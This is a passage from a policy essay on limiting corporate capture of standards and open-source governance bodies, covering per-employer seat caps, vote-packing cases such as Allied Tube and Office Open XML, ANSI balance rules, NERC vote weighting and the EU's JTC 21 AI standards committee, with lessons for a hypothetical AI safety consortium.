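
A fixed formula would avoid this conflict, because seats would increase with membership without a vote each time. The formula could be less generous than the PyTorch Foundation's. With one seat for every ten Gold members, the 50 Gold members would have five seats on a board of 13. The Platinum members would still win any ordinary vote if they all agreed, but a two-thirds majority would require nine votes, so they would have to persuade at least one Gold representative.

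## Limits on seats per employer, and how votes have been packed

Even when a formula fixes how many seats each membership tier gets, people from one company can hold several of them. Larkspur, the hypothetical AI developer, might use its top-tier membership to appoint one person to the governing board, while the maintainers elect a second Larkspur engineer and a third represents a university where she also teaches. An affiliation cap prevents this by limiting how many seats people from one employer or corporate group may hold.

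Caps on seats per employer are common in open-source software, and they stop a company from filling a committee with its own staff. But they usually don't limit who elects the committee, so a company that can't win more seats can still try to bring in more voters.

### Five caps compared

A steering committee of seven governs Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run large applications in data centers. The project's election rules set "a maximum of one-third representation on the Steering Committee from any one company", or two of the seven members. *PEP 13* (2018), the governing document of the Python programming language, creates a council of five and provides that "at most 2 members of the council can work for any single employer."

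The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic standards. Its nominating committee chooses candidates for most of its leadership posts. The committee's chair draws the ten voting members at random from volunteers, but "no more than two volunteers with the same primary affiliation may be selected."

Single companies often dominated the cloud projects that make up OpenStack. The foundation behind OpenStack, now called the OpenInfra Foundation and part of the Linux Foundation, allows a company and its related companies at most three representatives on its governing board. The company can appoint or nominate one, and the individual contributors can elect up to two more of its employees. The Document Foundation, the German non-profit behind the office software LibreOffice, allows at most two of its seven directors to share an affiliation.

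| Body | Voting seats | Most seats for one company | Fewest companies that could hold a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes steering committee | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Python Steering Council | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| IETF nominating committee | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenInfra governing board | 24, if it has eight Platinum members | 3 | 5 |
| The Document Foundation's board | 7 | 2 | 2 |

In three of the five bodies, two companies that agree can outvote everyone else. Two seats can also be enough for a veto. Under the Kubernetes steering committee's charter, removing a member takes six of the seven votes, so two members from the same employer can block each other's removal even if the other five support it.

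OpenInfra's cap is a fixed number, so although it looks the strictest, it weakens if the board shrinks. Platinum members, Gold members and individual contributors each get the same number of representatives. If the foundation shrank to three Platinum members, the board would have nine seats, and two companies could hold five of them by appointing one person each and winning all three individual seats. A cap written as a fraction avoids this if it is drafted consistently. Kubernetes' rules allow up to one-third in one sentence and require less than one-third in the next. Both limits allow two people from the same employer on a committee of seven, but on a committee of nine the first allows three and the second only two.

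A cap can also override the voters' choice. If three of the five winners in a Python council election work for the same company, the lowest-ranked of them loses the seat to the candidate in sixth place. Python accepts this because even the appearance that one company dominates the language could erode trust. But the cap doesn't apply to the core team, the trusted contributors who elect the council. Amending the constitution or removing a council member through a no-confidence vote takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so a company that employed more than a third of the voters could block either one even if it held no seats.

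### When a job change or merger breaks the cap

Suppose two members of the Kubernetes committee work for one company and a third works for a startup. If the company buys the startup, its employees hold three of the seven seats without an election. The same thing happens if the third member leaves the startup to join the company.

Under Kubernetes' rules, enough of the three must resign to restore the limit. If none of them will, all three lose their seats and the project holds special elections, which gives them a strong reason to settle it among themselves. Python also requires someone to resign but doesn't specify who. The people who drafted its rules discussed this in 2018 in the thread *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee if two candidates*, where a participant who had written a rival proposal was unhappy with his own solution of asking the member whose term ended first to leave.

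If the rules don't say who must leave, the employer could press the most independent of the three to go, since it has some hold over all of them. The OpenInfra Foundation's earlier bylaws, from its time as a separate organization, even let a Platinum member whose new appointee broke the cap decide which other director should resign, and it could pick an employee whom individual contributors had elected. If that director refused, the people who had elected them would meet to vote on the removal. A mechanical rule would be safer. For example, the person with the fewest votes at the last election could leave, with any appointed director leaving before an elected one.

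Who fills the empty seat also matters. Python's council appoints a replacement itself. Kubernetes first offers the seat to the runner-up from the last election, so the remaining members can't use a vacancy caused by a merger to appoint an ally.

The rules for granting exceptions to the cap matter as much as the cap itself. OpenInfra's earlier bylaws allowed a waiver only if two-thirds of the directors approved it, not counting those in breach of the cap. The current charter applies the limit "unless otherwise approved by the Governing Board", and ordinary board decisions need a simple majority of those present. That clause does not stop a company's representatives from voting on its own exception.

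### The steel makers' 155 recruits

Many US states and cities adopt the National Fire Protection Association's (NFPA) model electrical code as law. In 1980 the NFPA considered a proposal to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US maker of steel conduit, stood to lose sales to plastic. An NFPA expert panel had already approved the proposal, which needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting in May.

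Allied and other steel companies agreed to bring as many voters as they could. The U.S. Court of Appeals' *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* describes how Allied arranged for 155 people to join the association and attend the meeting, including employees, sales agents, the agents' employees and the wife of its national sales director. Allied spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses, or about $650 per vote. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote.

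Counting the other steel companies' recruits, the group had 230 votes, as a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. Without Allied's 155 votes, it would have passed by 390 to 239.

Indian Head, which made the plastic conduit, appealed to the NFPA's board. The board turned it down because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking any. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, which triples damages, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before tripling, according to Judge Lumbard. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that companies have a right to lobby for favorable laws, even together and even to hurt a competitor. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that this right did not protect Allied. The Court reasoned that private standard-setting can benefit competition only if it has safeguards against bias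 by members with an economic interest, and that obeying an association's rules is no defense if the rules lack those safeguards.

In 1980, the NFPA did not require a delay between joining and voting. It now requires people to have been members for at least 180 days before they vote at its technical meeting. This rule would have stopped the steel companies, which were still making their plans in February for a vote in May. It would be less effective against a company that planned a year ahead, which is possible because the NFPA revises its electrical code on a published three-year schedule.

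A limit on votes per employer would have excluded most of Allied's staff from voting. But it would have counted the sales agents and their employees as independent because they worked for other firms, even though their livelihoods depended on selling Allied's products.

### One vote per company at IEEE 802.20

The NFPA's recruits had no history with the association. In the dispute over IEEE 802.20, people had already earned their votes by turning up.

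The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up the 802.20 working group in 2002 to write a standard for mobile broadband. Participants in such groups voted as individuals, regardless of employer, and gained the right to vote by attending several meetings. A company that could afford to send 20 engineers, or hire 20 consultants, therefore got 20 votes.

Competitors complained that the group favored technology from Qualcomm. In June 2006 the IEEE's standards board suspended the group until October, after a preliminary investigation pointed to a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The group resumed with new leadership under an oversight committee. In July 2007 the IEEE 802 executive committee changed the voting system to give each company or other organization one vote, however many people it sent.

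The group had lacked a limit on votes per company and a reliable way to find out whom each participant worked for. The IEEE's general rules now treat people as affiliated with their employer and with anyone who pays for their participation, directly or indirectly. Combined with one vote per organization, this would probably have prevented a company from winning by sending more people, as long as participants disclosed their backers honestly. Without the affiliation rule, a company could easily have evaded the new voting system by paying 20 consultants from 20 separate firms, who could have claimed 20 votes.

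One vote per company has drawbacks too. Engineers can no longer vote against their employer, and a company with two participants has the same vote as one with 50 who do most of the work. The change also came late for the 802.20 group. The IEEE approved its standard in June 2008, but the mobile industry mostly adopted other technologies, and the group went dormant in 2011.

### Office Open XML and the Swedish vote

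Limiting each company to one vote can't stop a company from recruiting others to vote with it. In 2007 Microsoft wanted international recognition for Office Open XML, the file format of its Office software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already approved a competing format. National standards bodies voted at ISO, and each consulted its own committee of interested companies and agencies.

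Sweden's committee met in late August to decide how the country would vote. Twenty-three companies, many of them Microsoft business partners, joined shortly before the decision. The committee voted 25 to 6 in favor, with 3 abstentions, so the 23 newcomers could outvote everyone else. A letter then came to light in which a Microsoft employee suggested to partners that they could expect marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft called the letter a mistake by one employee and said it had told the partners to disregard the offer.

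The Swedish Standards Institute annulled the vote because it discovered that one company had voted more than once, not because of the newcomers or the letter. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

Shortly before the international ballot closed on September 2, several countries upgraded to full voting membership of the responsible committee, which was the same maneuver at the level of countries. ISO reported that 53% of full members' votes were in favor, short of the required two-thirds, and that 26% of all votes were against, just over the 25% limit. A Swedish yes would not have changed the outcome. After a meeting in Geneva to revise the text, a second count in March 2008 produced 75% in favor and 14% against, and the format became a standard. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

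Sweden had a rule against double voting, and it worked. But there was no waiting period, so a company could pay the fee and vote almost at once. Annulling the vote did not stop companies from doing this again, and if every company had voted only once, the 23 newcomers' votes would probably have stood. A six-month waiting period would have kept the newcomers out of the August decision, but it might not have kept them out of the second round in March, because they would have qualified by then if they had remained members.

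It is hard to establish how much the recruitment affected the final result. Some national bodies may have switched to yes because the revised text resolved their objections, and business partners can have honest reasons to support a format they already sell. The timing and the offer of support made the Swedish case suspicious.

### Subsidiaries, consultants and partners

A company that faces a cap can split itself up, pay people who aren't its employees, or rely on firms that need its business.

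3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for 4G and 5G mobile networks, gives each individual member one vote, but separate legal entities in the same corporate group can each become members, often through different regional organizations. Ericsson, for instance, has had Swedish, American and Japanese companies on the membership list. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body and one of 3GPP's partners, also admits companies from one group separately, but gives more votes to members with higher turnover in the field. Multinationals have ordinary reasons to join this way, since their local companies employ engineers and deal with local regulators. 3GPP also settles most questions by consensus, so extra votes matter less there than in a body that votes often. But a formal vote takes 71% to pass, and every extra membership makes it a little easier for a group to block one.

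The usual defense is a related-company test. OpenInfra's charter treats companies as related if one owns more than 50% of the other, or if a third company owns more than 50% of both. Only one company in a related group may appoint or nominate someone to the board. The Linux Foundation's charter for the PyTorch Foundation has the same definition but not that limit on board seats. The Linux Foundation therefore already has wording that would stop sister companies from each appointing or nominating someone to PyTorch's board.

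Python's rule mentions only a "single employer". *PEP 8015*, a rival proposal that the core team did not choose, expressly counted subsidiaries of one company together. In hard cases, Kubernetes has committee members without a stake in the question decide whether a subsidiary is independent.

Consultants need a different test because nobody owns them. OpenInfra's earlier bylaws counted independent contractors as affiliated with a company if they had earned more than $60,000 from it in the previous 12 months. The current charter refers only to employees, so a contractor paid $200,000 a year by a member seems to fall outside the cap. A draft bylaw for the Django Software Foundation, which supports a popular tool for building websites, would go further than either by counting board seats, significant consulting work and ownership as affiliation (jefftriplett, 2025, *Add Board Affiliation and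 Co-Affiliation limits (4.9 and 4.10)*).

Partner firms and dependent customers are the hardest to deal with. Allied's sales agents and Microsoft's Swedish partners were real businesses with their own owners, so most would pass any test based on ownership or employment. A consortium can't sensibly bar every firm that buys from or sells to a large member, because in AI that would exclude almost everyone.

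### What a 50% test misses in AI

A 50% ownership test would not combine Microsoft and OpenAI, both Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, despite their close ties. When they renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Under OpenInfra's old threshold for contractors, a freelance engineer who earned $61,000 from a company counted as affiliated with it. It seems odd that another company with a $250 billion contract with that company would not count as affiliated.

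None of this lets Microsoft instruct OpenAI's representative, and OpenAI, as such a large customer, also has leverage over Microsoft. But the tie is a reason to check how the two companies vote, especially on questions where both would gain, such as a protocol feature that favored Microsoft's cloud.

Lowering the threshold to, say, 20% would combine Microsoft and OpenAI, but it would miss smaller stakes that come with large contracts. Counting any substantial investment or contract would combine too many companies. In November 2025, Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which Amazon and Google already backed. If the rule grouped all companies linked by a chain of such ties, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and Google would count as one member, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to share a seat even though they compete directly.

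Treating ties in pairs would be more practical. Each member could disclose every stake above 5% in another member, and every contract with another member that provides more than a tenth of either side's revenue or computing power, though the exact thresholds are debatable. Linked members would both keep their seats, but they could not serve as chair and vice chair at the same time, and neither could vote on whether the other had broken a rule. The consortium should also count each pair as allied when it calculates the combined voting power of allied members.

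### Waiting periods, attendance and disclosure

Waiting periods are easy to run and work best against recruits who care about only one vote. Under OpenInfra's earlier bylaws, individual members had to wait 180 days before voting. The current charter leaves the details of elections to a separate policy.

Other bodies ask for evidence of work. To join The Document Foundation, people must show more than three months of contributions and plan to continue for at least six more. Kubernetes gives a vote to project members who made a minimum number of contributions in the past year, and people whose work isn't counted can apply using a form. A work requirement is harder to get around than a fee, but Kubernetes counts comments and bug reports as well as code. AI agents can produce these in bulk, so a body that uses such a threshold should probably check the quality of some of the contributions.

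Attendance rules favor whoever can pay for travel. The IETF used to require volunteers for its nominating committee to have attended three of the last five meetings, in practice in person. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) sets out the current rules, which also count logging in to a single session of an online meeting. People can also qualify through recent work as a group's chair or as an author of standards. These rules let in experienced people who couldn't afford to travel. They also cut the cost of making a volunteer eligible from three trips to almost nothing, although the process still takes at least eight months.

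Duke calculated how many volunteers an attacker would need for a better than even chance of winning six of the ten places if 300 other people volunteered. With no cap, one organization would need 365. With the cap of two places per employer, it would need at least two partners, and Duke estimates that the three would need 771 volunteers in total.

That second figure looks too high. The chair goes through a randomly ordered list and skips anyone whose organization already has two places, so three organizations that flood the pool will fill their six places quickly. In a model of this draw, they reach even odds with a little under 600 volunteers. The cap still makes an attack considerably harder, and several hundred unfamiliar names would be conspicuous. Three organizations can't get a seventh place however many people they send, so the committee can protect itself further by requiring seven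 votes for a decision.

These rules all depend on knowing whom people work for. The IETF doesn't routinely verify the primary affiliations that volunteers declare, but it publishes them with the volunteers' names, and anyone in the community has at least a week to challenge the selection. Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025) lists departing members' employers next to their names. Kubernetes also bars companies from campaigning for their employees and requires candidates to have endorsements from voters at three different employers.

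Looking only at a person's primary affiliation is too narrow for AI, where a professor may also advise a developer, hold its shares and run experiments on computing power it donated. Asking who pays for a person's participation, as the IEEE does, is better, but a safety consortium should also ask about research grants, shares and donated computing power, and repeat the questions every year.

### Removing voters at The Document Foundation

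An organization can also change the result of a vote by removing people who would vote the other way. By April 2026, The Document Foundation had revoked the memberships of about 30 people who worked for or contracted with Collabora, LibreOffice's largest contributor. The removed members may still contribute, but they can no longer vote or run for the board. Brockmeier (2026), in *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation*, reports that Collabora's 47 contributors had made 43% of LibreOffice's code changes in the previous 12 months.

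The foundation says it had to act to keep its non-profit status. It says earlier boards awarded development contracts to companies with representatives on the board, and let such companies sell LibreOffice in app stores without paying for the trademark. Collabora's side denies wrongdoing. Michael Meeks, a former director who works there, says that directors stayed out of decisions on contracts their companies were bidding for, and that the latest audit confirms that no funds were misused. The foundation has not published the audits.

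The affiliation cap did not fail here. At the time, two of the seven directors worked for Collabora and a third, Thorsten Behrens, was affiliated with another company, CIB. Behrens joined Collabora only in 2025, through a merger. The dispute was about directors' conflicts of interest, which a limit on seats can't address. Those conflicts call for rules on who may vote on a contract and independent checks on the price.

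The foundation removed the members under a bylaw that its board approved in January 2026, by five votes to one. The bylaw requires members to resign if their company is involved in a legal claim with the foundation. Those who refuse can lose their membership and may not reapply for at least three years. The two sides' lawyers were consulting each other, but no lawsuit was under way. Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers* calls the removals "guilt by association" and says those removed include seven of the project's ten most prolific core developers of all time. Collabora also announced it would reduce its work on LibreOffice and concentrate on its own version.

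The timing makes the foundation's explanation harder to accept. The election process for a new board should have begun in October 2025, and the current board's term ended in February 2026. By late April there had still been no election, and about 30 likely opponents had lost their votes. The board may have had sound legal reasons. They would have been more credible if it had fixed the list of voters on the date the election was due, so that the new bylaw affected no one's vote until after the election.

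## Balance between interest groups and the right to appeal

A cap on seats per employer would not have stopped the steel companies that packed the 1980 vote on plastic conduit, because they were separate companies that wanted the same result. Formal standards bodies try to deal with this by sorting voters into interest categories, such as producers and users, and limiting the weight of each category's votes. Many must also answer objections from the losing side, and the objectors can appeal if they don't get a proper answer.

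### What ANSI requires

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), whose panel reversed the forensic training standard in 2026, publishes a rulebook called the *Essential Requirements*. It applies to any organization that wants ANSI to approve its work as an American National Standard. Three of the rules concern who takes part:

- Openness. Anyone whom the standard directly and materially affects may participate. The organization can't reserve votes for its own members, and its fees must not be an undue barrier.
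- Balance. The organization must look for participants with different interests, and consider at least producers, users and a general-interest category. On a committee that writes safety standards, no category should have more than a third of the members. On other committees, no category should have a majority.
- Lack of dominance. No person, organization or interest category may dominate the process and shut out fair consideration of other views.

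The PyTorch Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation would both fail ANSI's openness rule because they tie votes to membership. The rule applies to them only if they ask for ANSI's approval.

The one-third limit is flexible. ANSI describes it as the historical criterion for balance, and an organization that doesn't meet it must reach out to the missing groups or get ANSI to approve a different formula. A committee with too many producers can therefore keep working if it shows that it looked for members from other groups and didn't find them.

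Many of these committees approve a standard if two-thirds of the votes are in favor, not counting abstentions. The one-third limit is just low enough to prevent a veto under that rule. Suppose a safety committee has 10 AI developers, 10 companies that use their models, and 10 academics and consumer advocates. If the developers all oppose a strict test and everyone else supports it, the test passes with exactly 20 of 30 votes. Replacing one academic with an eleventh developer would give the developers a veto. The test would also fail if one supporter abstained, because 19 of 29 votes is only 65.5%.

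A member who expects to lose the vote can still put an objection in writing. ANSI's rules then require several steps:

1. The organization tries to resolve the objection, and tells the objector in writing what it decided and why.
2. If the objector isn't satisfied, the organization reports the objection to the whole committee, and members may change their votes.
3. The objector can appeal within the organization, which must handle the appeal impartially.
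4. After that, the objector can appeal to ANSI, which checks whether the organization followed its procedures.

ANSI's panels don't rule on technical questions. If a university group wanted a safety test to allow thirty attempts per model and the committee allowed only one, the group could make the committee explain its choice in writing, but ANSI would not decide which number was right. Written explanations are still useful because, if the hypothetical developer Larkspur kept getting its way for bad reasons, the committee's replies to objections would be some of the best evidence of it.

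Larkspur can appeal too. If a strict test can't take effect until all appeals are over, Larkspur might be able to release its next model untested by filing an appeal it expects to lose. A safety consortium could reduce this risk by setting short deadlines or by applying the test provisionally while it hears the appeal.

### How the electricity industry counts votes

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid. In the United States, they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. NERC lets any number of eligible organizations vote but limits the combined weight of each interest group's votes.

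Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small electricity users. A segment has a weight of 1 if at least ten of its members vote yes or no. If fewer do, its weight is 0.1 for each of those voters. If *y* members of a segment vote yes and *n* vote no, the segment adds its weight times *y*/(*y* + *n*) to the yes side. A standard passes if the yes side has at least two-thirds of the total weight and if at least three-quarters of the people who signed up for the ballot respond. A no vote counts in this calculation only if the voter gives a reason.

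Here is an invented ballot with five segments:

| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Weight on the yes side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 54 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Generators | 72 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Regional grid operators | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Large electricity users | 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Small electricity users | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | 132 | 29 | 4.1 | 2.40 |

In a simple count, 82% of voters support the standard. But yes votes carry only 59% of the weight (2.4 out of 4.1), so the standard fails.

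This makes packing a large segment nearly useless. If 100 more generators joined and all voted yes, the result would rise only to 60%. Packing the small segments works much better. If five recruits joined the large users and five joined the small users, and all ten voted yes, the result would rise to 69% and the standard would pass. So NERC's system depends heavily on checking who qualifies for each segment, especially those with few voters.

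A company can also legitimately qualify for several segments. A utility that owns power lines, generates electricity, supplies customers and trades power can register once in each of four segments, with a different representative in each. An AI company that builds models, rents out computing power and sells applications could do the same in a consortium that copied these rules.

Segment weights also don't help when most of the industry opposes a standard that the public needs. NERC has a special rule that lets its board step in when a ballot blocks something the federal regulator has ordered. The board first used it in August 2024, after voters repeatedly rejected a standard on how wind, solar and battery plants should behave during grid disturbances.

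### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act, has no one-third limit. Its experts draft the standards in working groups, and national delegations vote on them. In *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who the experts work for. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had a result in mind, but it explains its method and gives its numbers.

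| Background | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies supplied 78 of the 143 people, or 55%. The observatory found most of the 143 by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom others had described as members, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It could not confirm every membership, and it missed people who don't advertise their work on the committee.

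The missing people could change the result. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. The observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership, but consultants may have more to gain from advertising it than civil servants do.

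The count is also better evidence of an industry majority than of dominance by US technology giants. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, for American ones. The claim that the giants dominate rests mainly on interviews with participants, many of them anonymous. One officer on a national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work there and at most five write the standards. If so, four well-prepared Microsoft employees, who made up 3% of the total, could have a larger share of the influence.

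The European Commission has changed its account of how many experts come from industry. In January 2025 it accepted that industry was still the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire, which it said showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

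Both majorities could be real. If the observatory's 24 consultants had all described themselves as independent, companies would make up only 38% of the same 143 people. Whether JTC 21 looks balanced may therefore depend on how one classifies consultants, who don't have to disclose their clients publicly. Outsiders can't check how the questionnaire classified them, because only participants and some officials can see its results.

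Large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's rules on quality management, according to an expert whom the observatory interviewed. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard. The Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because it deals with risks to an organization instead of risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies apparently didn't get what they wanted, which is some evidence that they hadn't captured the committee on this question. But the argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some participants suspected that the delay was deliberate.

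### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC, the organizations that run JTC 21, are private, so the inquiry was about whether the Commission supervised them properly.

The observatory wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a declaration would exclude every company that provides AI systems and much of the expertise JTC 21 needs. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but a weak one against disclosing who employs them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes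 the affiliations of volunteers for its nominating committee and still gets plenty of volunteers.

The Commission also said it didn't have the experts' affiliations. The platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Anyone applying a one-third limit to JTC 21 would first have to ask its members whom they work for.

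The two sides disagreed about how the law applied to minutes and drafts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling doesn't cover documents from the drafting stage, since a draft has no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The Commission's main defense was that it checks the result. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems. The Commission also assesses each finished standard before publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect. After that, EU governments and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. Anyone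 may comment on a draft during the public consultation, known as the Enquiry. But a consumer group that thinks the final text is too weak can't trigger a formal objection alone, whereas under ANSI's rules it could appeal.

The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision is a fair answer to the charge that nobody supervises JTC 21, but it doesn't establish that the committee is balanced, which would have required a different inquiry.

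### Skipping a vote to save time

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC loosened their own procedure. The standards had missed the Commission's deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, the two organisations' technical boards agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

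Normally a working group writes a draft, national bodies vote on it at the Enquiry stage, the group deals with their comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. The CEN and CENELEC boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the Enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the formal vote. Comments from the Enquiry would be left for the next version.

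MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants opposed the change. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) noted that JTC 21's chair had prepared a plan to take experts' concerns into account.

Postponing the comments seems more serious than using a small drafting group, which worries critics most but can't publish anything without a positive vote by the national bodies. Under ANSI's rules, an organization has to answer an objection before it approves a standard. Here, a consumer group could point out a real flaw during the Enquiry, and companies could still rely on the flawed version until the next one came out. It also matters that the experts were already active, because people with time to take part are often paid by their employers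 to attend.

CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026. It covers quality management, the subject of the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The working group had agreed on the draft unanimously on October 14, 2025, the day the boards' three-day meeting began. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, a European consumer organization, with contributing from the beginning. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to October 14.

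Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for Enquiry only in May 2026. EN 18286 took about nine months to get from Enquiry to publication, so at the same pace the risk management standard would appear in early 2027. The delays have already affected the law. In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers named late standards as one reason complying with the AI Act had become a heavier burden than they expected.

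### Votes for countries instead of companies

The EU has also tried to limit companies' influence by changing who votes. Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, applies when the Commission asks a European standards organization to write a standard. Only representatives of national standards bodies may then decide whether to accept the request, whether to start the new work it needs, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard.

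The main target was ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, where companies are direct members and those with higher turnover have more votes. The Commission had complained earlier that year that some multinationals held more votes there than bodies representing entire groups of stakeholders. It also left ETSI out of its request for AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory says this was reportedly because the Commission thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

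The regulation changed much less for JTC 21, because national bodies already voted in CEN and CENELEC. Each body consults a committee of its own members, where companies are well represented. When the observatory checked, industry had more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one.

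A multinational can also join the committee of every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. This gives the company some influence over how those countries' positions come across, but not three votes, because a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed on.

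National voting still makes it harder for a company to take control. A company that could once cast its own votes now has to persuade several committees, each with other members who may disagree. The EU could make control harder still by having national bodies record experts' employers and share the lists. The national bodies could then tell when a single company was active in seven delegations, which no country can see from its own list.

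### Friendly users and empty seats

Interest categories work only if people in different categories want different things. In the committee of 30, the 10 companies that use AI models might all be startups that build on Larkspur's model and get a discount from it. They count as users, so the committee satisfies the one-third limit. But together with the 10 developers, they have the 20 votes needed to approve a lenient test, even if every academic and consumer advocate objects.

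Finer categories would help, for example by separating companies that depend on one developer from those that could easily switch. But under ANSI's rules, the organization that writes the standard proposes its own categories, so a dominant contributor with influence over the staff might shape them before anyone votes on a test. The consortium could reduce this risk by letting an outside body approve the categories.

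A seat for the public also does little if nobody has the time and money to fill it. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and taking part in meetings was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to documents. Experts typically pay for their own travel, which is a minor expense for a large company.

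The EU's answer is to pay for participation. It funds four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting of all kinds. The Commission reports these average annual grants and describes what each organization does on JTC 21:

| Organization | Interest | Annual EU grant | Role on JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
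| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

Three of the four are clearly active, and one leads the group that wrote EN 18286, so the funding seems to produce real participation. It doesn't guarantee work on AI, since ECOS gets more than twice as much as ETUC and does less on JTC 21. None of the four has a vote. They can persuade a working group during drafting, but they can only object if the national delegations later weaken the text.

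An AI consortium could copy the grants and add votes. It should probably fund the grants from general membership fees and let someone other than the members choose who receives them. If Larkspur paid a consumer group's travel costs directly, the group might hesitate to oppose Larkspur.

### Slow consensus and a second track

Formal standards bodies usually seek consensus, meaning broad agreement after a serious attempt to resolve objections. Seeking consensus protects members in the minority but takes time, while AI developers release new models every few months.

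In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied how commercial conflict affects standard setting at the IETF, which relies on "rough consensus" instead of formal votes. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a big business, the typical time to finish a standard more than doubled. Simcoe estimated how commercial each working group was by comparing the company email addresses on its discussion list ("suits") with those from universities and non-profits ("beards").

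More complicated technology could also have caused the slowdown, so he compared standards with other documents that IETF working groups publish, such as background information. These go through a similar process, but companies have less reason to fight over them. A higher share of suits went with longer delays for standards but not for the other documents. This suggests that the slowdown came at least partly from conflict over who would gain from a standard.

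A balanced committee deliberately includes people who disagree, and their disagreement slows it down. If companies are allowed to release their models until a standard takes effect, the delay benefits those that dislike the standard. NERC's special rule addresses this problem by letting the board act when voters won't.

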